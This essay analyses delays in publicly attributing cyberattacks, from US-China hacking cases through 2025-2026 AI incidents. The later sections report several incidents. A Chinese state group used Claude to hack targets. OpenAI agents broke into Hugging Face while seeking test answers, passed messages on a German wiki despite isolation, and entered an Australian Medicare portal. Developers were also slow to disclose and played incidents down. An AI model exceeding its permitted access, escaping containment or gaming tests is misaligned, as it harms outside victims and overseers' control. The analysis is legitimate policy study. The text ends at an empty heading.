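About a month before Xi's state visit, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The department attributed the platforms to QTFY, a group it called state-sponsored, whose members worked for a company in Nanjing. Attorney General Todd Blanche described "indiscriminate hacking activities sponsored by the People's Republic of China".

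The accusation was specific about the state's role. The department said the company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. An FBI affidavit described successful break-ins in September 2024 at three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and another health agency. A department trying to avoid offending Beijing before a summit would not write such a statement.

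The Justice Department corrected its hacking announcement two days later, on 28 August. The original listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and other federal bodies among the hackers' victims, although according to the affidavit, an attack on NASA in 2019 and attempts on the Senate in March 2026 had failed. The department changed "victims" to "among the targets". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that the department said it wanted the text to match the affidavit.

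The department withdrew only the claims that its own affidavit contradicted. The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) notes that the change came after the Chinese embassy had rejected the accusation. Diplomatic pressure seems unlikely to explain the change, though, because Beijing objected to being accused at all, and the department kept the accusation. The error was still embarrassing because the government had to take back part of an accusation, a situation Obama's officials had feared in 2016.

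On 8 October the Justice Department (2026) seized two more tools, Microscan and FishHub, and linked them to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company with government contracts. Investigators said the tools had helped hackers scan a power company in South Carolina and break into about 20 Taiwanese universities. The department had announced no criminal charges by 12 October (The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*). The Treasury had already sanctioned the company in January 2025, before Trump returned to office.

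Seizing domains is a penalty of sorts, since the hackers have to rebuild. It costs American exporters nothing and gives Beijing little to retaliate against, but it may not achieve much. In September 2024 the FBI broke up a network of more than 200,000 infected devices linked to Integrity Tech, yet some of the company's tools were still accessible afterwards.

### Sanctions over Google's secrets

A recent case suggests that trade interests do not always remove the penalty. On 19 October 2026, a month before the planned summit in Shenzhen, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over AI secrets taken from Google. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) cites a 2023 law against the theft of trade secrets as the legal basis.

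Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of the secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. The sanctioned companies include a start-up he founded and MiraclePlus, a well-known investor in Chinese start-ups. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Ding's company money in exchange for a stake, which MiraclePlus denies in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Beijing said it would take unspecified "necessary measures" in response.

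The government risked much less here than it would have by sanctioning the Ministry of State Security, because it did not depend on a start-up or its investors to keep rare earths flowing. The sanctions also do not establish that the Chinese state was involved. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January, but a judge later dismissed those counts, and the Justice Department is appealing (Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). That leaves ordinary theft of trade secrets, for which he received a year in prison.

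### What holding back can buy

Officials in the 2000s had better reasons not to accuse China openly than the short-term export gains critics sometimes cite. Trade with China made many goods cheaper and gave American companies a large new market. Nobody knows how China would have behaved if the United States had accused it openly in 2003, when the evidence was weaker and few companies were willing to help. Beijing might have stolen just as much and cooperated less on everything else.

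A close relationship can also give the accuser leverage. Xi wanted a successful visit in 2015 and access to the American market for his companies, so the prospect of sanctions mattered to him. A government that has already cut most of its ties to a rival has fewer penalties left to use, as the Treasury found with Russia in 2016.

By 2025 China could threaten American factories by restricting rare earth exports. That made the truce more valuable to Washington and the sanctions harder to impose. The sanctions might not have achieved much, since a spy agency is unlikely to keep much property where the Treasury can freeze it. Giving up a mostly symbolic penalty to keep factories supplied may well have been a sensible choice.

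The next summit always seems to be close. Between the truce of October 2025 and November 2026, Trump and Xi had met in Beijing, Xi had made a state visit to Washington, and the two were due to meet again in Shenzhen. If officials hold back before each meeting and then avoid spoiling the goodwill after it, they will never find a good time to impose a penalty. Pearl told Axios that halting the sanctions would be "unfortunate" if it were more than a short-term tactic. Six months later, officials had still not acted on the longer list of companies.

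Trade by itself has done little to persuade China to stop stealing, despite hopes that it would. Theft seems to have fallen only around 2014 and 2015, when the United States named Chinese officers and then threatened sanctions.

### Counting the cases

The cases since 2014 suggest that trade and diplomacy now remove penalties more often than they prevent accusations.

| Date | Diplomacy at the time | Who the government blamed | Penalty |
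|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | No summit close | Five Chinese army officers | Criminal charges |
| June 2015, personnel files | Xi due in September | Nobody formally | None |
| September 2015, trade secrets | Xi due within days | China, since 2014 | Sanctions withheld |
| December 2018 | Truce 19 days old | Ministry of State Security | Charges against two men; no sanctions |
| December 2025, Salt Typhoon | Truce five weeks old | Companies linked to the ministry and army, since August | Sanctions reportedly halted |
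| April 2026, distillation | Trump due in Beijing in three weeks | "Foreign entities, primarily in China" | No blacklisting by mid-October |
| June 2026, Entity List | After the May summit | More than 100 firms approved but not officially listed | Withheld |
| August 2026, QTFY | Xi due in September | Hackers working for the ministry and army | Domains seized |
| October 2026, Google's secrets | Summit due in November | Five Chinese companies | Sanctions |

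Only the cases of the personnel files and the Entity List look like failures to name the attacker, and something other than trade better explains the silence over the personnel files. In a July 2026 speech, Trump also accused China of stealing voter data but imposed no penalty. A government may even find an accusation useful during trade talks, because it sounds tough and risks less than sanctions would.

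American officials have also withheld sanctions when no trade truce was at stake. In July 2021 the Biden administration and many allies publicly blamed China's Ministry of State Security for hacking Microsoft's email servers. The administration announced criminal charges against four people but no sanctions, although it had no summit with Xi to protect. Officials sometimes withhold penalties because they doubt the penalties will work or because allies won't join in.

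The table also has a bias that checking cannot remove, because it contains only accusations that governments made and penalties that somebody leaked. An official who argued for sanctions and lost has a reason to call a reporter. When officials decide early not to investigate, or a company persuades them to drop a case, nobody may have a reason to talk. In March 2026, for example, the FBI told Congress that hackers had entered some of its networks holding information about people under investigation. According to The Indian Express, press reports later attributed the break-in to China. If reporters had not followed it up, the case would not look like a delayed accusation.

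No one yet knows how many accusations trade has prevented, and the number could be larger than the number in the table. Historians may eventually find some of these missing cases. The 2014 indictment covered hacking as far back as 2006, and the public learned of the 2009 break-in at Coca-Cola three and a half years after it happened.

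## How the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 became public

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, accused a Chinese state group of using Claude to spy. In the summer of 2026 several companies' models broke into outside computers without a human attacker directing them. Both are hostile AI activity, which covers attacks by a state or group using AI and harmful unauthorised AI actions. An unauthorised AI action is one that an AI system takes against outside computers or people without permission from its developer or user.

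In 2016 American intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence about Russian hackers. But the best record of what an AI model did is usually in its developer's files, so a government may not be able to name the attacker until the developer discloses what happened.

### The Chinese group that used Claude

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days it closed the accounts involved, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity.

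Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

The American government does not seem to have made a matching accusation that autumn, although the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic to testify in December. Anthropic, like Mandiant in 2013, had named a Chinese group before Washington did. Unlike Mandiant, it published no technical indicators, and some security researchers complained that they could not check its account. The company also had to correct a claim about how fast the AI had worked, but it did not change its accusation.

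### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published the first public account of the attack on it, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company said "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model the system used. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so the victim was the first to tell both a government and the public.

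Five days later, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models."

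The agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had been looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets but had not looked for anything a human attacker could sell.

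OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* describes a later analysis by Hugging Face that dates the hacking to 9–13 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face compromise the next day. When the two companies compared evidence, they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation but needed OpenAI's records to make sense of it.

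The companies had been in touch before then. According to its own report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Fox Business's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report that the two companies did not communicate until 20 July. Both accounts could be true if Reuters' sources meant only contact about who was responsible.

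Most of this delay looks like ignorance. Paganini (2026) reports in *Reuters* that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI. But OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July had not understood what the agents were doing. As at the DNC in 2015, the people who received the warning did not pass it high enough.

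OpenAI's account of its initial response lists its contacts with Hugging Face, CrowdStrike, two outside research groups and a software supplier, but does not mention a government. Hugging Face, the victim, did not press for blame either. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

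The research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had set the terms of the review. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). The findings are therefore good evidence about the attack on Hugging Face but provide little evidence about what else OpenAI's agents did that summer.

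### The German wiki

On 4 September, a team of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to pass messages to one another. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

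The researchers thought OpenAI had known for months. The site's moderators began deleting the posts in June. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI did not claim that the report had surprised it. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Citizen Digital, links the statement to Reuters' own report on the site.

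OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide". OpenAI did not say when any of these agencies had heard about the wiki.

The discovery brought a sharper response from Congress. In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped and acted without permission (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He cited an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked why OpenAI had given the outside reviewers data from only a limited period, and set a deadline of 24 September.

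### Tests at other companies

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first admission, Anthropic said that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Some of these problems began with outside contractors. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model got into a real website and operated it with credentials it had found. OpenAI said Irregular had paused the tests and had found no effect beyond the site's data. Irregular had also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment.

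By late September the list also included Meta and Google. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had tried to get into companies, universities or government organisations, sometimes successfully. Once OpenAI had admitted to the worst case, other developers had less to fear from admitting to smaller ones, and a new reason to search their records. OpenAI found the Australian case described below during a review begun partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

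### The Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website with figures on Australian health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it got into the Medicare portal. It read public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, and wrote a small test file to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records.

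Documents that the government later released put the intrusion between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which looks like a slip.) The sequence after that comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

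- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirmed the weakness in the portal and reported the matter to the national cyber security centre.
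- **19 September:** the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.
- **24 September:** the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public.

OpenAI had most of a month to find a person to call. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI also played the matter down in its email, first describing a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified and only further down explaining what the model had done with it. An employee sorting an inbox that also receives hoaxes could easily mistake such a message for an ordinary bug report.

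OpenAI passed up two chances to tell the public about the Medicare intrusion. It had known about the intrusion for at least two weeks when it published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August. On 16 September it launched the promised framework with six example cases, and again left Medicare out. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, which may explain the omission. Announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it invites others to use it, which is a fair reason to delay telling the public but also a reason to tell the victim quickly.

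The Australian government also waited before speaking publicly. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Even if the government had wanted to keep the breach quiet, it could not have done so for long, because OpenAI could have announced it at any time.

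### American government websites

On 25 September, a day after Albanese's announcement and a day after Blumenthal's deadline, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also misbehaved on American government websites that summer. The New York Times had the story from security researchers and a person familiar with the episodes. Three agencies were involved:

- **The Census Bureau.** An agent found login details that someone had left exposed online and used them to get data. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that OpenAI accepted that the agent should not have used them. The data was public anyway.
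- **The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).** Agents copied public information from its website and shared it on an online forum.
- **The Education Department.** Transluce, a company that studies the safety of AI models, said an agent had tried to hack the website of the department's civil rights office and failed. OpenAI said it was still investigating.

OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach and that it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks". Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was dealing with the most serious ones first.

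News outlets described the same events differently. SecurityWeek's headline, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), is almost neutral. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) says the agents had gone "rogue". DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, presents the attempt on the Education Department as fact. He notes that former officials had warned in August that AI agents might get into government systems by accident.

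Transluce found more activity that nobody has firmly attributed. It involved sites belonging to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* adds sites of five state governments, from California to New York. Transluce could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible for all of it. Some may have come from another company's agents or from a person using an AI tool. Each developer can search its own records, but an outsider reading a government server's logs may be unable to tell whose agent was involved.

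### How long each disclosure took

The table shows the number of days from each act to the first public account of it, except in the Claude case, where the count begins when Anthropic noticed the activity.

| Case | Date of the act | Developer knew | Government told | Public told | Days to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese group using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | About late September, by Anthropic | 13 November, by Anthropic | About 59 |
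| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July, by the victim | 16 July, by the victim; 21 July, by OpenAI | 7 for the attack, 12 for the culprit |
| German wiki | By June 2026 | Apparently June | Unclear | 4 September, by researchers | At least 66 |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic | At least 91 for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September, by OpenAI | 24 September, by the prime minister | 98 |
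| American government sites | Summer 2026 | Unclear | Weeks before 25 September, by OpenAI | 25 September, by the press and OpenAI | Unclear |

The Hugging Face incident became public fastest because the victim noticed the attack and disclosed it without waiting to learn who was responsible. Incidents that the victim didn't notice took two months or more to become public.

The Medicare case took 98 days to become public. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. For at least 29 more, it knew but did not tell Australia. The government then took 14 days to disclose the incident, and most of those passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Australia's political leaders were silent for about five days, part of which they spent finding out what had happened. By comparison, the Dutch government was silent for 174 days in 2018.

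Governments have so far added little to these delays, at least in the one case with a full set of dates. But they also discovered very little. A developer, a victim, researchers or reporters supplied the facts each time, and Albanese was the only head of government to break the news himself. The table leaves out any incident that a developer has found but not disclosed, or has never noticed. The wiki is in the table only because a few researchers rebuilt its deleted pages.

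### How Canberra and Washington spoke

Albanese made his announcement while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, after a phone call with Altman. He said he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern", that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, and that the way it had done so was unacceptable. According to Albanese, Altman accepted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch".

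His deputy, Richard Marles, called the intrusion "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards". He also said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and did not sit behind "a particularly high fence". He was worried because the agent had bypassed the security without anyone asking it to.

The government then set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. It also promised to find out why its security agencies had missed the intrusion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that investigators were checking three other systems, two of them belonging to state governments. Albanese made the doubtful assumption that the agent's interest in medicine spending was commercial. OpenAI said the agent was answering questions in a test. A government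 that speaks early about an AI incident can misjudge the system's purpose, much as analysts can misjudge why a foreign state broke in.

The American response to the September disclosures came mostly from the agencies involved, each speaking about its own data. The SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and did not know of any unauthorised access to non-public information. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the information was public and contained no private data. The Education Department said its reviews had found no effect on its website or databases. All three agencies offered reassurance and none accused OpenAI of anything, so their statements barely count as official recognition.

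Members of Congress differed in tone. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman about Hugging Face, saying that safety, security and innovation "must coexist" and that they looked forward to working with industry. Blumenthal expressed "serious alarm" and said the break-ins could be a federal crime. As in September 2016, individual legislators went further than the administration.

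The two governments reacted differently partly because the incidents differed. An agent reached non-public files on an Australian server, while on the American sites that OpenAI confirmed, the agents obtained only public information. A prime minister has more reason to complain about a breach of non-public files. Still, officials would normally condemn a person for using someone else's login details to enter a government system, whatever the data was worth. And the Hugging Face attack was more serious than either, its victim had headquarters in New York, and the American company responsible had already admitted it.

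Australia has also been more open about its own part. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Gallagher gave parliament the emails and messages about the Medicare case. They show which day each office learned of it and how long the first warning went unread. The only public information about timing for the American agencies is OpenAI's phrase "in recent weeks".

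## What would slow a government in naming hostile AI activity

A government that finds an AI system in its networks could face one of three situations. A foreign state may have used the system to attack, as Chinese hackers used Claude in 2025. A foreign developer's system may have acted without permission, which is how the Medicare intrusion looked to Australia. Or the system may belong to a domestic developer, like the OpenAI agents that misbehaved on American government websites. Escalation, partisan concerns and economic interests matter to different degrees in each case. No known case involves a Chinese developer's system acting on its own against the United States, so any account of how Washington would respond to one is conjecture.

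### Telling an order from an accident

In 2016 American analysts had to work out which government was behind the hackers in the DNC's network. When the intruder is an AI system, analysts may also have to work out whether anyone ordered the intrusion.

The victim's records show what the agent did but may not show what it was told to do, because its instructions are in the records of whoever was running it. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was researching health spending for a test, yet it left a file on the server, as a human intruder might. An analyst in Canberra who had only the server's logs could reasonably have suspected a spy.

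Knowing which model was used in an attack does not establish who used it. The Chinese group in 2025 used an American model. China leads in open-source models, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Anyone can download and run such a model, so a criminal in a third country could use a Chinese one to attack an American network. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but he did not name the people using them in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

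Officials can mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate against a government that did nothing. They can also mistake an attack for an accident and let the attacker off. Baliga and colleagues' model of deterrence shows how a few accidents could protect a guilty state. Take a defender who retaliates only when more than 75% sure. The numbers here are invented:

1. Out of every 100 intrusions that leave a certain kind of evidence, a foreign government ordered 80 and other hackers carried out 20. The defender is 80% sure and retaliates.
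2. That country's AI systems then cause 10 accidents that leave the same evidence.
3. The government is now responsible for 80 intrusions out of 110, or about 73%, and the defender no longer retaliates.

A state could blame its next attack on a runaway AI agent. Doubt about whether an attack was deliberate would slow an accusation, because officials who want an "absolutely solid" finding, as Haines did in 2016, would have to rule out an accident as well as identify the right country.

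A government could still make part of the accusation by saying whose system broke in and admitting that it doesn't know whether anyone gave the order. Google did something similar in 2010, when it said an attack had come from China but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. Such a statement might be safer than an ordinary accusation, because it blames a company and lets the other government fix the problem without backing down. But officials who suspect a deliberate attack and want to avoid a confrontation would also be tempted to call it an accident, which is convenient for both sides.

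Fear of escalation becomes a reason to speak if an American AI system breaks into a foreign network. If an American developer's agent got into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would suspect Washington, and the quickest way for Washington to calm Beijing would be to say whose agent it was and hand over the records.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China announced a partial remedy at the end of Xi's state visit in September 2026. The White House said they would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed the channel a day later, but wrote "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

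The idea of an emergency line had failed once before. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in California, where Xi seemed serious about it. When the delegations met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said they tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments.

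Nobody has published rules for the channel. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue around it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

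The channel could help most with accidents. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company and Beijing warned Washington before the victim noticed, American officials would have good reason to believe the warning, because a state that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to announce it. A warning sent after the victim had traced the agent would be much weaker evidence, since a guilty state could say the same thing. Technical staff on both sides could also compare evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July.

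Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but probably none of the incidents disclosed in 2026 would have met Chan's, so the channel would have gone unused all summer.

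A government can also share only what its developers have told it. Triolo therefore thought both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. In the weeks before OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion, an American official with a direct line to the victim's government would have had no information about it to send.

The channel cannot do much about deliberate attacks, because faster communication doesn't stop an attacker from denying responsibility. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides the incidents it might cover into accidents during AI research and intentional attacks that use AI. The obvious precedent for the second type is the cyber hotline of 2016, on which Russia denied everything. China has also consistently denied hacking.

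Using the channel could delay a public statement, even if it helped officials learn the facts sooner. Triolo said the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If Washington published what it had learned in confidence, Beijing might not use the channel again.

Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, offer a reasonable answer to some of this in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). They want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. The American and Russian officials who used their hotline in 2016 had never used it before. Regular alerts about small incidents would give each side some idea of how honest the other tends to be.

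### The parties and the president

Trump opposes most restrictions on AI. VOA reports that he has rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, and called it "almost completely good" while admitting to "some bad elements". When he and Xi agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

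On the other side, some Democrats want to stop the most advanced work. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, which warned that humanity could lose control of such systems. She doesn't speak for the whole party, and Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee had taken a much friendlier tone with OpenAI in July.

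The effect of an accusation on this argument would depend on the culprit. If China had used AI to attack, naming it would support the administration's policy, because Bessent argues that keeping American companies ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration would then have a political incentive to speak out, perhaps too loudly, as Trump did about the voter files in July.

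A runaway system from a Chinese developer would be more awkward. The administration could present it as proof that Chinese companies are careless, but Ansari could answer that American developers have had the same trouble and that the incident shows why both countries should stop.

The White House would be in the worst position if the system came from an American developer. Admitting that an American company had lost control of an agent that did serious harm would give supporters of a pause their best argument. An accusation would help the president's opponents, which is a stronger reason for keeping quiet than Obama's advisers had in 2016, when they feared that accusing Russia would seem to help their own candidate. Nobody has shown that such a calculation affected the mild American statements of September 2026, and the incidents they addressed gave officials little to condemn.

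The pressure may be weaker than this suggests. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital is not trying to influence an election, so voters have less reason to divide along party lines than participants in Tomz and Weeks's experiment did. Republicans also disagree about how hard to press the AI industry, at least over selling chips to China. Staying silent is also riskier when the opposition can investigate. Republicans did badly in the midterms, and GZERO Media expects Democrats to control both houses in the next Congress. An official who hid an incident in December 2026 might have to explain it to a hostile committee the following spring.

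Governments could reduce this pressure by giving the decision to a panel of civil servants, as Canada does during election campaigns. A panel for hostile AI activity would need a different threshold, though, because few AI incidents would threaten an election.

### A boom that officials don't want to disturb

Major technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in combined market value on Monday 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had resigned over the weekend after the press reported his affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claim groundless. New limits on chip sales were also announced that Monday, so the scandal may not explain the whole fall.

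No AI system had attacked anybody in that case. An official deciding whether to announce that a leading developer's agents had disabled a hospital network could expect investors to be at least as nervous, and would know that the president counted the boom among his own successes. The loss from an announcement would be immediate and visible, while the benefit would go to future victims who might never know about it. The same imbalance discouraged complaints about stolen trade secrets, but here much more money would move in a day.

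The Nvidia affair may also be a case of official silence. GZERO Media writes that Trump learned about the relationship in the autumn of 2025, did nothing, and took Huang to Beijing the following May. Trump disputes this. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, when a reporter said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned him, Trump replied that he had not heard any such thing and doubted that the woman was a spy. If the warning did reach him, economic interest is only one possible reason for his silence. Counter-intelligence officers often prefer to keep watching a suspect, and officials may have lacked proof.

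There is better evidence that diplomacy slowed the chip limits, which close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Bessent had pushed for the limits for months. According to a Washington Post report repeated in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, Trump asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, three times for further restrictions, and Lutnick objected that they would start a trade war. Trump was undecided. On the day he left for Asia, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there" (quoted in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

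Trump's administration announced the limits that same day anyway, three days before he met Xi. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, yet Xi met Trump at the airport and hugged him. This suggests that a government need not avoid all offence before a summit, though Beijing had not yet decided how to respond. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

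### When the developer holds the evidence

When an AI acts without authorisation, its developer has the best records, so the government depends for evidence on a company that may be the culprit. In an ordinary cyberattack, the company with the best records is usually the victim, which wants the attacker caught.

A developer in that position can protect itself without lying. It can take a long time to check its facts, limit which records outsiders see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, or play the matter down, as OpenAI did in its email to Australia. Officials may also be reluctant to criticise a company that has just called them, because they want the next one to call too. This reluctance is conjecture, and Albanese's public anger at OpenAI is evidence against it.

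When a state misuses a developer's model, the developer is a witness to the attack and has less to hide. It can even name the attacker itself, as Anthropic did in 2025, and gain a reputation for vigilance.

The evidence is hardest to get when the developer is Chinese. Its records are in China, where an American court order has little force, and Beijing might treat a request for them as spying. American intelligence agencies might obtain some of the records secretly, but they would then have a source to protect, which was one of the better reasons for silence in 2016.

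### Why a culprit at home might come out sooner

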